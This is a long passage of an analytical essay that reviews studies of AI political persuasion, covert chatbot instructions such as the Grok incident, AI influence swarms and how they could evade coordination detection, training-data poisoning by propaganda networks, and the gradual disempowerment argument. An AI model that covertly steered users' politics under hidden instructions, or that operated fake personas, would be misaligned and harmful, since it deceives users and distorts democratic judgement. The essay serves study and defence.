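The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both correlations are based on few cases. A standard calculation gives the second a 95 percent confidence interval from about -0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

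The findings about facts are better supported because they appeared in both experiments. Telling the model to give information about the issue made conversations better at changing opinions, but no better at producing signatures. In the second experiment, this strategy increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

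The AI models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The models were therefore mostly getting existing supporters to sign, which is what an organizer does when a cause has many supporters but few volunteers.

Signing a petition is one of the easiest political acts. It takes a minute, and signers don't risk arrest if too few others join. Strikers lose wages and protesters may risk prison, so an assurance problem, in which people hold back because they doubt enough others will join, could prevent strikes and protests even if it barely affects petitions. The researchers also paid participants and note that they tested only fairly undemanding actions.

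Even for riskier actions, an average effect wouldn't be enough to predict what a crowd does. In Granovetter's example of a riot that ends with one participant, two of the 100 people need to see two others rioting before they join, and nobody would join after seeing only one. If a chatbot persuaded one of those two to join after seeing a single rioter, all 100 people would riot. If it instead persuaded each of the 20 most reluctant people to join after seeing ten fewer rioters than before, there would still be one rioter.

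### AI against expert human persuaders

Campaigns already have skilled persuaders, so AI matters more if it can outdo them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, then rated their agreement again. One group of persuaders consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

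| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits with *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues and found that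 they changed opinions most when they packed conversations with factual claims.

In the comparison with experts, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. A group could therefore agree on what to do because its members had heard the same convincing falsehoods.

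The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but in this study they had to type. Canvassers can talk much faster than they can write, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that field experiments have consistently found in-person contact to be the most effective way to mobilize people. The results show that AI is better than canvassers at text conversations, but they don't show that it is better at canvassing overall.

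AI's advantage did extend to prompting a simple action. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

The effects faded considerably. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading matters more for a vote several months away, or for a movement that needs people to keep turning up, than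 for an immediate action such as giving a signature, which still counts if the signer loses interest.

### Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

These experiments guaranteed that people would have a persuasive conversation. A company whose chatbot already talks with millions of people could try to influence them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before a user types anything.

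In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about unrelated subjects, including baseball and how often HBO had changed its name. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), an "unauthorized modification" on May 14 had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who was responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported. Two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler," and xAI removed another directive, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

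One person with the right access can evidently change a chatbot's political answers overnight. But the May replies were poor propaganda, because they were so out of place that users quickly noticed them, and some undercut the claim. For example, the reply about HBO quoted in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) mentioned that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime.

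A subtler instruction might escape notice for longer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, paid US voters to use it, and after four weeks randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

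The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a vote on a $1,500 monthly basic income.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention the policy, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to all the groups' apps to create more chances for it to come up. Even then, 40 percent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

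The average effect across a group can be written as:

Average effect = share of people reached × average effect on the people reached

Here, 0.034 = 0.60 × e, so e is about 0.057 standard deviations. This assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people whose chatbot never mentioned basic income. That is plausible, but the instructions might also have changed how the chatbot discussed the economy. Velez and colleagues make a similar assumption but count only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The instructions raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations.

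By either estimate, limited reach explains only part of the weak result. Under the first estimate, the covert group would have moved by about 0.22 standard deviations (0.60 × 0.36) if limited reach were the only problem. That estimate implies that limited reach reduced the effect by a factor of 1.7, and that the weaker effect on the people reached reduced it by a further factor of 6.3.

A passing remark is a much weaker form of persuasion than a whole conversation. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many of the covert remarks also came long before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. But the fading of the effect over time probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Among people whose conversations offered a chance to bring up basic income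 within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was still only about two-fifths that of the open conversation, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but would be more likely to get caught. Participants in the covert group already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Auditors could also detect a change by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. However, Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be persuasive or give it biased sources.

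Their experiment also measured opinions, which the petition experiments suggest are a poor guide to action. A chatbot could help one party without changing anyone's mind by quietly reminding that party's supporters to vote.

### Who gains from cheap persuasion?

For now, most chatbot users give a company few opportunities to influence an election. Conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. In about one conversation in 10,000, the user asked for a voting recommendation. Because chatbots have so many users, these small shares can still represent many people, and the number may grow as people rely on chatbots for more things.

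AI companies could also gain power over campaigns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if every campaign came to depend on AI persuaders, the suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models argue for. The choice of supplier may already matter. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments, and that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models tested.

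A campaign without its own chatbot has to get people's attention first, often by sending text messages. A strategist told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person usually writes the opening text and an AI system takes over when somebody replies. One firm said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. At that rate, a million texts asking people to sign a petition would lead to about 10,000 conversations. If the people who replied were as easy to persuade as the paid participants in the UK, those conversations would produce about 1,970 extra signatures, or about one for every 500 texts.

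Ordinary texts have had a similar effect on a harder task, getting people to vote. In the 2018 US midterms, campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 400 people who received them, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). AI's conversational skill adds little if nearly everyone ignores the first message, so campaigns that can afford to contact people repeatedly have an advantage.

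Campaigns that use AI may also lose some goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. In both countries, people found outreach by an AI chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a person and thought worse of the organization behind it. But the researchers did not find a consistent drop in willingness to take part.

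Small groups could benefit most from using AI to do work they lack the volunteers for. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning a House seat in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI," but decided to use chatbots to text voters as another way to make people feel heard. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than a campaign's staff and volunteers could manage.

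A group with loyal members also has less need to buy attention. If it has 2,000 members and a quarter of them are willing to chat, that would be 500 conversations and, at the rate in the second petition experiment, about 100 extra signatures. A campaign texting strangers would need to send about 50,000 messages to get as many. This advantage depends on people already trusting the group, and large organizations have membership lists too. AI makes it cheaper to ask people to contribute, but it doesn't remove Olson's free-rider problem. A member who would rather let others strike still has the same reason to stay at work.

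### When rival campaigns cancel out

If two campaigns send equally persuasive chatbots to the same people, their effects on opinion should roughly cancel. One side can still gain an advantage by reaching more people or using a better model. The outcome also depends on whom each side talks to. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Poland and Canada, in which chatbots promoting a candidate appeared to have more effect on the candidate's opponents than on supporters. Two campaigns that each focused on the other's supporters might therefore bring the camps closer together.

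Groups that want to mobilize people have a reason to target those who already agree with them, because they are the most likely to act. Suppose two opposed movements each have 100,000 supporters and hold rallies in the same city. Each movement has AI conversations with a tenth of its supporters, which raise the share of those people who attend by 5 percentage points. Each rally grows by 500 people. The city then has 1,000 more people at opposing rallies, whereas 500 extra votes for each side would have left an election margin unchanged.

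Higher political participation on both sides can be good for a democracy, and it means AI has made each group better at acting together. It is more dangerous if the groups are organizing to stop each other from governing, or if the losing side refuses to accept an election result. The persuasion experiments tested petitions and donations, not actions like these, so they cannot show whether AI makes violent conflict more likely.

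### Would leaders want a divided public?

Cheap persuasion could also affect how leaders want public opinion to be distributed. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's views. The elite knows which of two policies it wants now but may want the other one later, and a large majority for the current policy could make it harder to switch.

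Let p be the share of the public that supports one of the policies. The elite can move this share to p′ at a cost that rises more and more steeply with the distance. It receives a fixed benefit whenever it enacts the policy it wants, and with opinion at exactly 50 percent it can enact either. Kunievsky proves that a single elite will always choose a p′ for which:

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|

In other words, it will either leave opinion alone or move it toward an even split.

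For example, suppose the elite values getting its way at 100 units and pays x²/10 units to move opinion by x percentage points. Its preferred policy has 70 percent support, but there is an even chance that it will want the other policy in the next period. If it does nothing now, it may have to pay 40 units later to bring support down to 50 percent, an expected cost of 20. If it brings support down to 60 percent now, it pays 10 units and has an even chance of paying another 10 later, for an expected total of 15. The elite therefore saves 5 units on average by weakening support for a policy it currently wants.

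When persuasion costs less, the elite intervenes in more situations. If the policy had 90 percent support, reversing the majority later would cost 160 units, more than the reversal was worth to the elite, so the elite would do best to leave opinion alone. If AI halved the cost of persuasion, the reversal would cost 80 units, and the elite would save money by lowering support to about 77 percent early on.

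An elite with a rival has a reason to avoid an evenly split public, because the rival could also win it over easily. If power will pass to an opponent who wants the opposite policy, the current elite might try to build a majority too large for the opponent to find worth overturning. At the original cost of persuasion, that majority would have to exceed about 82 percent. If persuasion cost half as much, the threshold would rise to about 95 percent, and if the cost fell by more than 60 percent, even unanimous support would be worth overturning. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations with two elites, the public returns to an even split when persuasion is very cheap. Cheaper persuasion can therefore unite or divide the public, depending on how cheap it becomes and whether the elite has a serious rival.

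"Polarization" in this model means only that a similar number of people support each policy. An evenly split public could be calm and friendly, and the elite in the model has no reason to make people hate each other. The model also assumes that the two elites take turns in power on a fixed schedule. Real leaders can lose office when they lose public support, which gives them a strong reason to keep a comfortable majority.

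The model also depends on opinions staying changed after the elite shifts them. In the comparison with expert persuaders, about 85 percent of AI's effect disappeared within five to ten months. If opinions revert that quickly, an elite gains little by dividing the public in advance and would do better to wait to persuade people until it needs a different majority. A government that could repeat its message constantly through schools, broadcasters and chatbots might make the change last longer. Kunievsky offers no evidence that any leader has yet used AI to divide the public for this reason.

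## Fake crowds and doubt about who is real

Someone who controls thousands of fake accounts can make a view look popular, whereas a political chatbot has to persuade people one conversation at a time. In the threshold model, people respond to how many others seem to have joined, so a fake crowd could lead them to join even if its arguments are poor. But once people know that crowds can be faked, they may also stop believing that real ones are genuine.

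### From botnets to AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, with five features. The agents:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to people's responses and to signals from the platform
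- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

Older botnets, networks of automated or centrally run fake accounts, mostly repeat the same material so that ranking algorithms treat it as popular. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a recent example of this from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. In October 2026, more than 50 fake accounts on X each posted once, in bursts timed to the second. Over 1,000 other accounts then pushed those posts into unrelated conversations an estimated 150,000 times in three days. An account in a swarm might instead spend months discussing football in a local group before mentioning an election, and it would word its opinion differently from the other accounts in the swarm.

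Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first. People would supply strategy, local knowledge and credibility, while AI would translate, produce content in bulk and help keep fake personalities consistent.

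AI agents have already handled every stage of several influence campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their messages, according to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 2026). The US officials and security researchers it cites linked the campaigns to Iran, China and groups in Israel, but considered them crude. The Jerusalem Post reported that IntelEye, an Israeli company, bought 10,000 accounts and gave AI agents control of them, though only about 1,000 worked. A co-founder said this was defensive research and that the agents had little success. These campaigns had several of the five features, but it is unclear how well the accounts adapted to people's replies.

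### What swarms might do

One danger is synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. Accounts in many separate communities could introduce the same claim, each in the local style, and like one another's posts. Readers would see seemingly unconnected people agreeing, perhaps even supporters of opposing parties, and might shift their own views to match. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present this as a projection, and the evidence so far covers only parts of this process. For example, they cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones.

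Swarms could also tell each group a different false story, which would make agreement between groups harder. Tailoring stories to every small community is another projection, but operators already tailor them to larger audiences. Doppelgänger told Americans and Israelis that support for Israel in both US parties was collapsing, while telling the French that spending on defense and Ukraine was causing cuts at home. Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, uses generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). According to a Lawfare podcast, the company's system builds psychological profiles and generates durable fake personalities. The leaked documents are better evidence of what the company is trying to do than of how well its system works.

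A third danger is harassment by thousands of AI personas that adapt to the target's replies, making an organized attack look like spontaneous public anger. The documented cases are simpler. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably at a Chinese company working for provincial governments, who asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting the dissident Li Ying. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. Harassment could weaken collective action without changing anyone's opinion by silencing the people who would act first, like the instigator in Granovetter's example, without whom there is no riot.

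Finally, operators can try to influence AI models themselves. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of poorly designed websites that few people visit. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that its main audience is web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training AI models. The publishing is documented, but its effect on later models is harder to establish. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) notes that chatbots occasionally link to material from foreign information operations, but a chatbot that searches the web can do this without having trained on the material.

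### How much a crowd's opinion is worth

The average of many people's guesses can be more accurate than an expert's, because some people guess too high and others too low. But the errors cancel out fully only if they are independent. Suppose there are n judgments, each with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the correlation between any two is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The sum of the judgments has a variance of nσ², plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives:

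Variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ρ is 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, which keeps shrinking as more people join. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however large the crowd. With 1,000 opinions and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.1009σ², about the same as for 10 independent opinions. If each person's guess has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 1,000 guesses has a standard deviation of about 0.6 when the guesses are independent and about 6.4 when their correlation is 0.1.

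One operator can produce nearly that much correlation with less than a third of the accounts. Suppose 700 people judge independently and 300 fake accounts all repeat one operator's judgment. About 9 percent of all pairs consist of two fake accounts, so the average correlation is about 0.09, and the 1,000 accounts together carry as much information as 11 independent people. A reader who could spot and ignore the 300 fakes would recover the information from all 700 people. The calculation assumes the operator's judgment is an honest guess, but an operator who lies also pulls the average in a chosen direction.

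Real people's opinions are rarely independent either, since they read the same newspapers and talk to one another. If the 700 people's errors already had a correlation of 0.1, adding the 300 fake accounts would reduce the crowd's value from about 10 independent opinions to about 7. A swarm therefore does the most damage where people would otherwise have thought for themselves. Elsewhere, it can still mislead a reader who mistakes 1,000 similar posts for 1,000 separate opinions and so trusts the result far too much.

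### How fakes and doubt affect collective action

In Granovetter's example of a riot that ends with one participant, nobody has a threshold of 1. A single fake rioter would raise the count to two, which is enough for the next people to join, and all 100 people would end up rioting. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that swarm accounts could work from the edges of social networks, where mobilization often begins.

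It is easier to fake a crowd for a petition, a boycott or a wave of online abuse than for a street protest. People who turn up to a protest can see if nobody else has come, and may then ignore the next call.

Doubt has the opposite effect. Suppose that people in Granovetter's original crowd, where everybody ends up rioting, assume that half of all visible rioters are fake. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter, counts that as half a person and does nothing, so nobody joins the instigator.

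That crowd is unusually fragile, so a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds is a fairer test. If c is the share of visible participants whom people believe to be real, the threshold model becomes:

r(t + 1) = F(c × r(t))

If the average threshold for joining is 25 percent, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, nearly everyone joins when people believe the whole crowd is real. If they assume that a fifth of it is fake, it stops growing at about 6 percent of the population, and if they assume that half is fake, it stops at about 4 percent. The tipping point comes when people assume that roughly 16 percent of the crowd is fake.

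Doubt about who is real can do harm even if no fake accounts exist. The harm comes from doubting more than the facts justify. If half of the visible supporters are fake, people who discount half of them have the count right. Excessive doubt also weakens common knowledge, since people learn little from seeing that thousands of others received a message if those others might all be software.

### Dismissing real evidence and real movements

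The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Suppose voters think there is a 10 percent chance that a minister takes bribes, and a 50 percent chance that a video would emerge if that were true. If a convincing fake would appear for only 1 percent of innocent ministers, seeing a video should raise the voters' estimate to about 85 percent. If fakes would appear for 25 percent of innocent ministers, the same video should raise it to only about 18 percent. A guilty minister therefore benefits from other people's fakes, even if voters reason correctly. In the same way, a real video of police violence could become less likely to bring people out to protest.

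Opponents can also dismiss a movement's supporters as bots or foreign agents. In June 2026, OpenAI described a campaign in which China-linked accounts posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity prices. The accounts were joining a genuine debate, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI did not claim foreign propaganda was driving opposition to data centers, and that the company is not a neutral party because it has sought money to build them.

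But the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had already said in May that negative feeling about data centers was not "organic" and could in some cases be linked to foreign money, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. A foreign operation that persuades nobody can still give a movement's opponents this kind of argument by getting caught. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think some operators may even welcome exposure, because it spreads confusion.

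People can also accuse accounts of being fake without any evidence of an operation. In 2026, viral posts claimed that strikes on data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots supporting the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. This removes one supposed reason for thinking that many accounts supporting these movements were fake, though it doesn't prove that all of them were real.

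### What influence operations have achieved

Skeptics can point to the best-known operation, in which the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian organization, ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. One study found that 1 percent of users accounted for about 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's posts, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, who cite the study, reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human labor limited how fast it could post and how much it could experiment.

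AI has removed much of that limit, but so far the main result has been more material. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that AI has increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns, rather than making them more sophisticated as researchers had expected. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a Russia-linked propaganda site that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This suggests that propagandists can produce more material without making it less believable, although they still need people to read it.

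Most fake accounts get very little attention. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* examined pro-Russia and pro-China fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that the typical account received one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Over this period, the operators halved their number of posts and used AI mainly for images and probably for translation. But about 15 pro-Russia accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers each and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, many from real people.

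In August 2026, Meta disclosed that it had removed an Iran-linked network of 35 accounts whose operators posed as activists, students and designers in US cities. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US Political Debate* (2026). The network appears to be the Iranian campaign in the New York Times investigation. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of that story, adds that the accounts tagged journalists and politicians in comments spreading memes and anti-Republican views.

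Follower counts can be misleading, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an account with 17,000 followers that had tweeted for three days in 2014 and then not again until 2024. Someone had probably hijacked it, so its followers may never have chosen to read propaganda.

The operations rated highest for impact did not depend mainly on fake crowds. Researchers often rate impact on the six-level Breakout Scale, where level 1 means a campaign stayed on one platform and did not spread to real audiences. The two China-linked campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June, including the one about data centers, scored no higher than 2, according to CyberScoop. In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first high ratings, a 5 to a Russian operation and a 4 to an Iranian one. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the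 Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets, though the articles often drew few comments. It also reports that the Russian group ran a supposed Latin American think tank with a fake, AI-generated leader and real local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian group released fake audio of a water-company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which shows that the story had reached officials. But the rating measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it changes what people believe or do.

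A fake consensus can also spread through people who mistake it for public opinion. In Africa, fake accounts have limited direct reach because only about 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025, and radio is still the most widely used source of news in the countries that pollsters surveyed. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that many journalists, politicians and religious leaders are online, and that their posts feed radio shows and conversations. A correction posted online may never reach the people who heard the claim on the radio.

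The evidence is fairly strong that typical known campaigns have failed to reach many people. It is weaker for the best campaigns, because nobody can measure the ones that escape detection. Two Six Technologies also excluded accounts that comment only on another country's politics and never mention Russia or China, which would most resemble members of a swarm. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

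### Defenses and anonymous dissent

Platforms can look for suspiciously coordinated accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that the company removes covert networks for deceiving people about who runs them, whatever they post, so it doesn't have to decide which political claims are true. Looking for coordination works well against accounts that post in the same second, but members of a swarm could vary their timing and wording.

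Looser detection rules would catch more fakes, but also more real people. Suppose 1 percent of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the real ones. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. Real protesters are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they suddenly start posting about the same thing at once. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose labels that users could choose to see or ignore. A mistaken label would do less harm than a mistaken ban, but swarms could abuse labels too, by reporting their opponents as bots.

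Another approach is to let people check the provenance of a message or recording, meaning where it came from. For example, a news agency can attach a cryptographic signature to a video that lets viewers confirm its source and detect later changes. This makes it harder for liars to dismiss signed recordings as fake. A signature does not show that the video gives a fair picture of events, however, and signing may make people more suspicious of unsigned footage, such as a video from a protester's phone.

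Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person. In the simplest version, the platform checks each user's identity documents. This makes large swarms expensive, but it also creates a list of names that a government could demand. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that requiring such proof could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, that millions of people online have no identification, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Checking faces or irises instead of documents also raises privacy problems.

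In a more private version, an organization confirms once that somebody is a real person who has not already registered, then issues them a digital credential. The person can use cryptography to prove to a platform that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. They can post anonymously, but cannot open 1,000 accounts that appear to belong to different people.

Dissidents would still have to trust whoever issues the credentials. A government that issues them could refuse them to its opponents or give thousands to its own propagandists. People could also sell or lend their credentials. Charging a small fee for each account would avoid the identity check, but at $1 each, a state could buy 10,000 accounts for only $10,000, and even a dollar could keep some poor users out. Running any of these checks on the Latin American employees of the Russian group's think tank would not have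 exposed it, because they were real people.

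## How automation could weaken workers and citizens

A group that organizes well still needs something to bargain with. Workers can pressure an employer because the business loses money when they stop work, and citizens can pressure a government because it needs their taxes, military service and obedience. If AI replaced enough of what workers and citizens provide, even large groups whose members trust one another could win very little.

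### Strikes when AI can do the work

Suppose a strike would normally stop 80 percent of a company's output. If AI can do three-quarters of the strikers' work, it makes up for 60 of those 80 percentage points, and the strike stops only 20 percent. In general, if the strikers produce a share s of output and AI can do a share a of their work:

Output lost = s × (1 − a)

Suppose a company's full production is worth $1 million a day, and AI lets it keep 80% of that production going during a strike instead of 20%. The strike then costs the company $200,000 a day instead of $800,000, so it can hold out four times as long for the same total loss, while the strikers' savings run out as quickly as before. The company may not even have to install the AI, because a union that knows the company could install it is in a weaker position when negotiating pay.

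The formula assumes that AI can replace each person's output separately, but in some kinds of production each step depends on the others. If AI can do every step of delivering parcels except driving the vans, a drivers' strike still stops every delivery. The drivers are also a smaller group than the original workforce, so by Olson's argument they should find it easier to organize. Partial automation can therefore shift leverage from most workers to a few, who keep it until a machine can do their job too.

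In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect other kinds of economic pressure to weaken as well. People can refuse to work in an industry they consider harmful, but this would have less effect if the industry could replace them with competent AI. Boycotts would also be less effective if ordinary consumers had a smaller share of the money.

### Why rulers make concessions

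The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the growth of democracy partly by rulers' fear of revolution. In a simple version of their argument, a concession that removes the threat of revolt is worth making if it costs the ruler less than the revolt would on average:

Largest worthwhile concession = chance of a successful revolt × ruler's loss if it succeeds

If a ruler could lose 100 units and the chance of that loss is 0.3, the ruler should be willing to concede up to 30 to avoid it. If AI surveillance or automated weapons cut the chance to 0.1, the limit falls to 10. A ruler who would lose less by crushing the opposition than by making the concession may not offer even that.

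Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also explains why citizens would demand votes instead of money. The danger of revolt is usually temporary, so a ruler can promise generous payments and stop them once the crowds have gone home. If a ruler paid citizens 30 only in years when they threatened revolt, and that happened one year in ten, they would receive an average of 3 a year. The right to vote is harder to withdraw, so rights that people won when they had more leverage might outlast that leverage, at least for a while.

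Governments also have reasons to look after people who would never revolt. A government that relies on income tax gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed, and one that needs a large army has to keep potential soldiers reasonably loyal. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence was a main reason states became more responsive to their people.

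### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system plotting to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
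3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behavior, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

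Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor. Businesses serve ordinary people largely because those people have wages to spend. Competition could change this even if no employer wanted it to, since companies that kept slower and more expensive humans in charge would lose business to companies that used AI instead. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. If people expect a machine to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which makes the machine more necessary.

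Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. People might grow richer while their share of the economy and their influence over it shrank toward zero. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities, even as the overall economy boomed.

The argument about culture starts with the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail, which limits the damage it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could produce and pass on ideas by themselves. A small example is "Sydney," an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, companies trained later models on text that included those posts, and models from other companies now behave similarly after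 a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only part of the process.

Governments could replace the taxes people pay with revenue from AI. They could also use AI in place of the police and soldiers who can refuse an order, and the officials and judges who interpret the law. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, write them and even explain what they mean.

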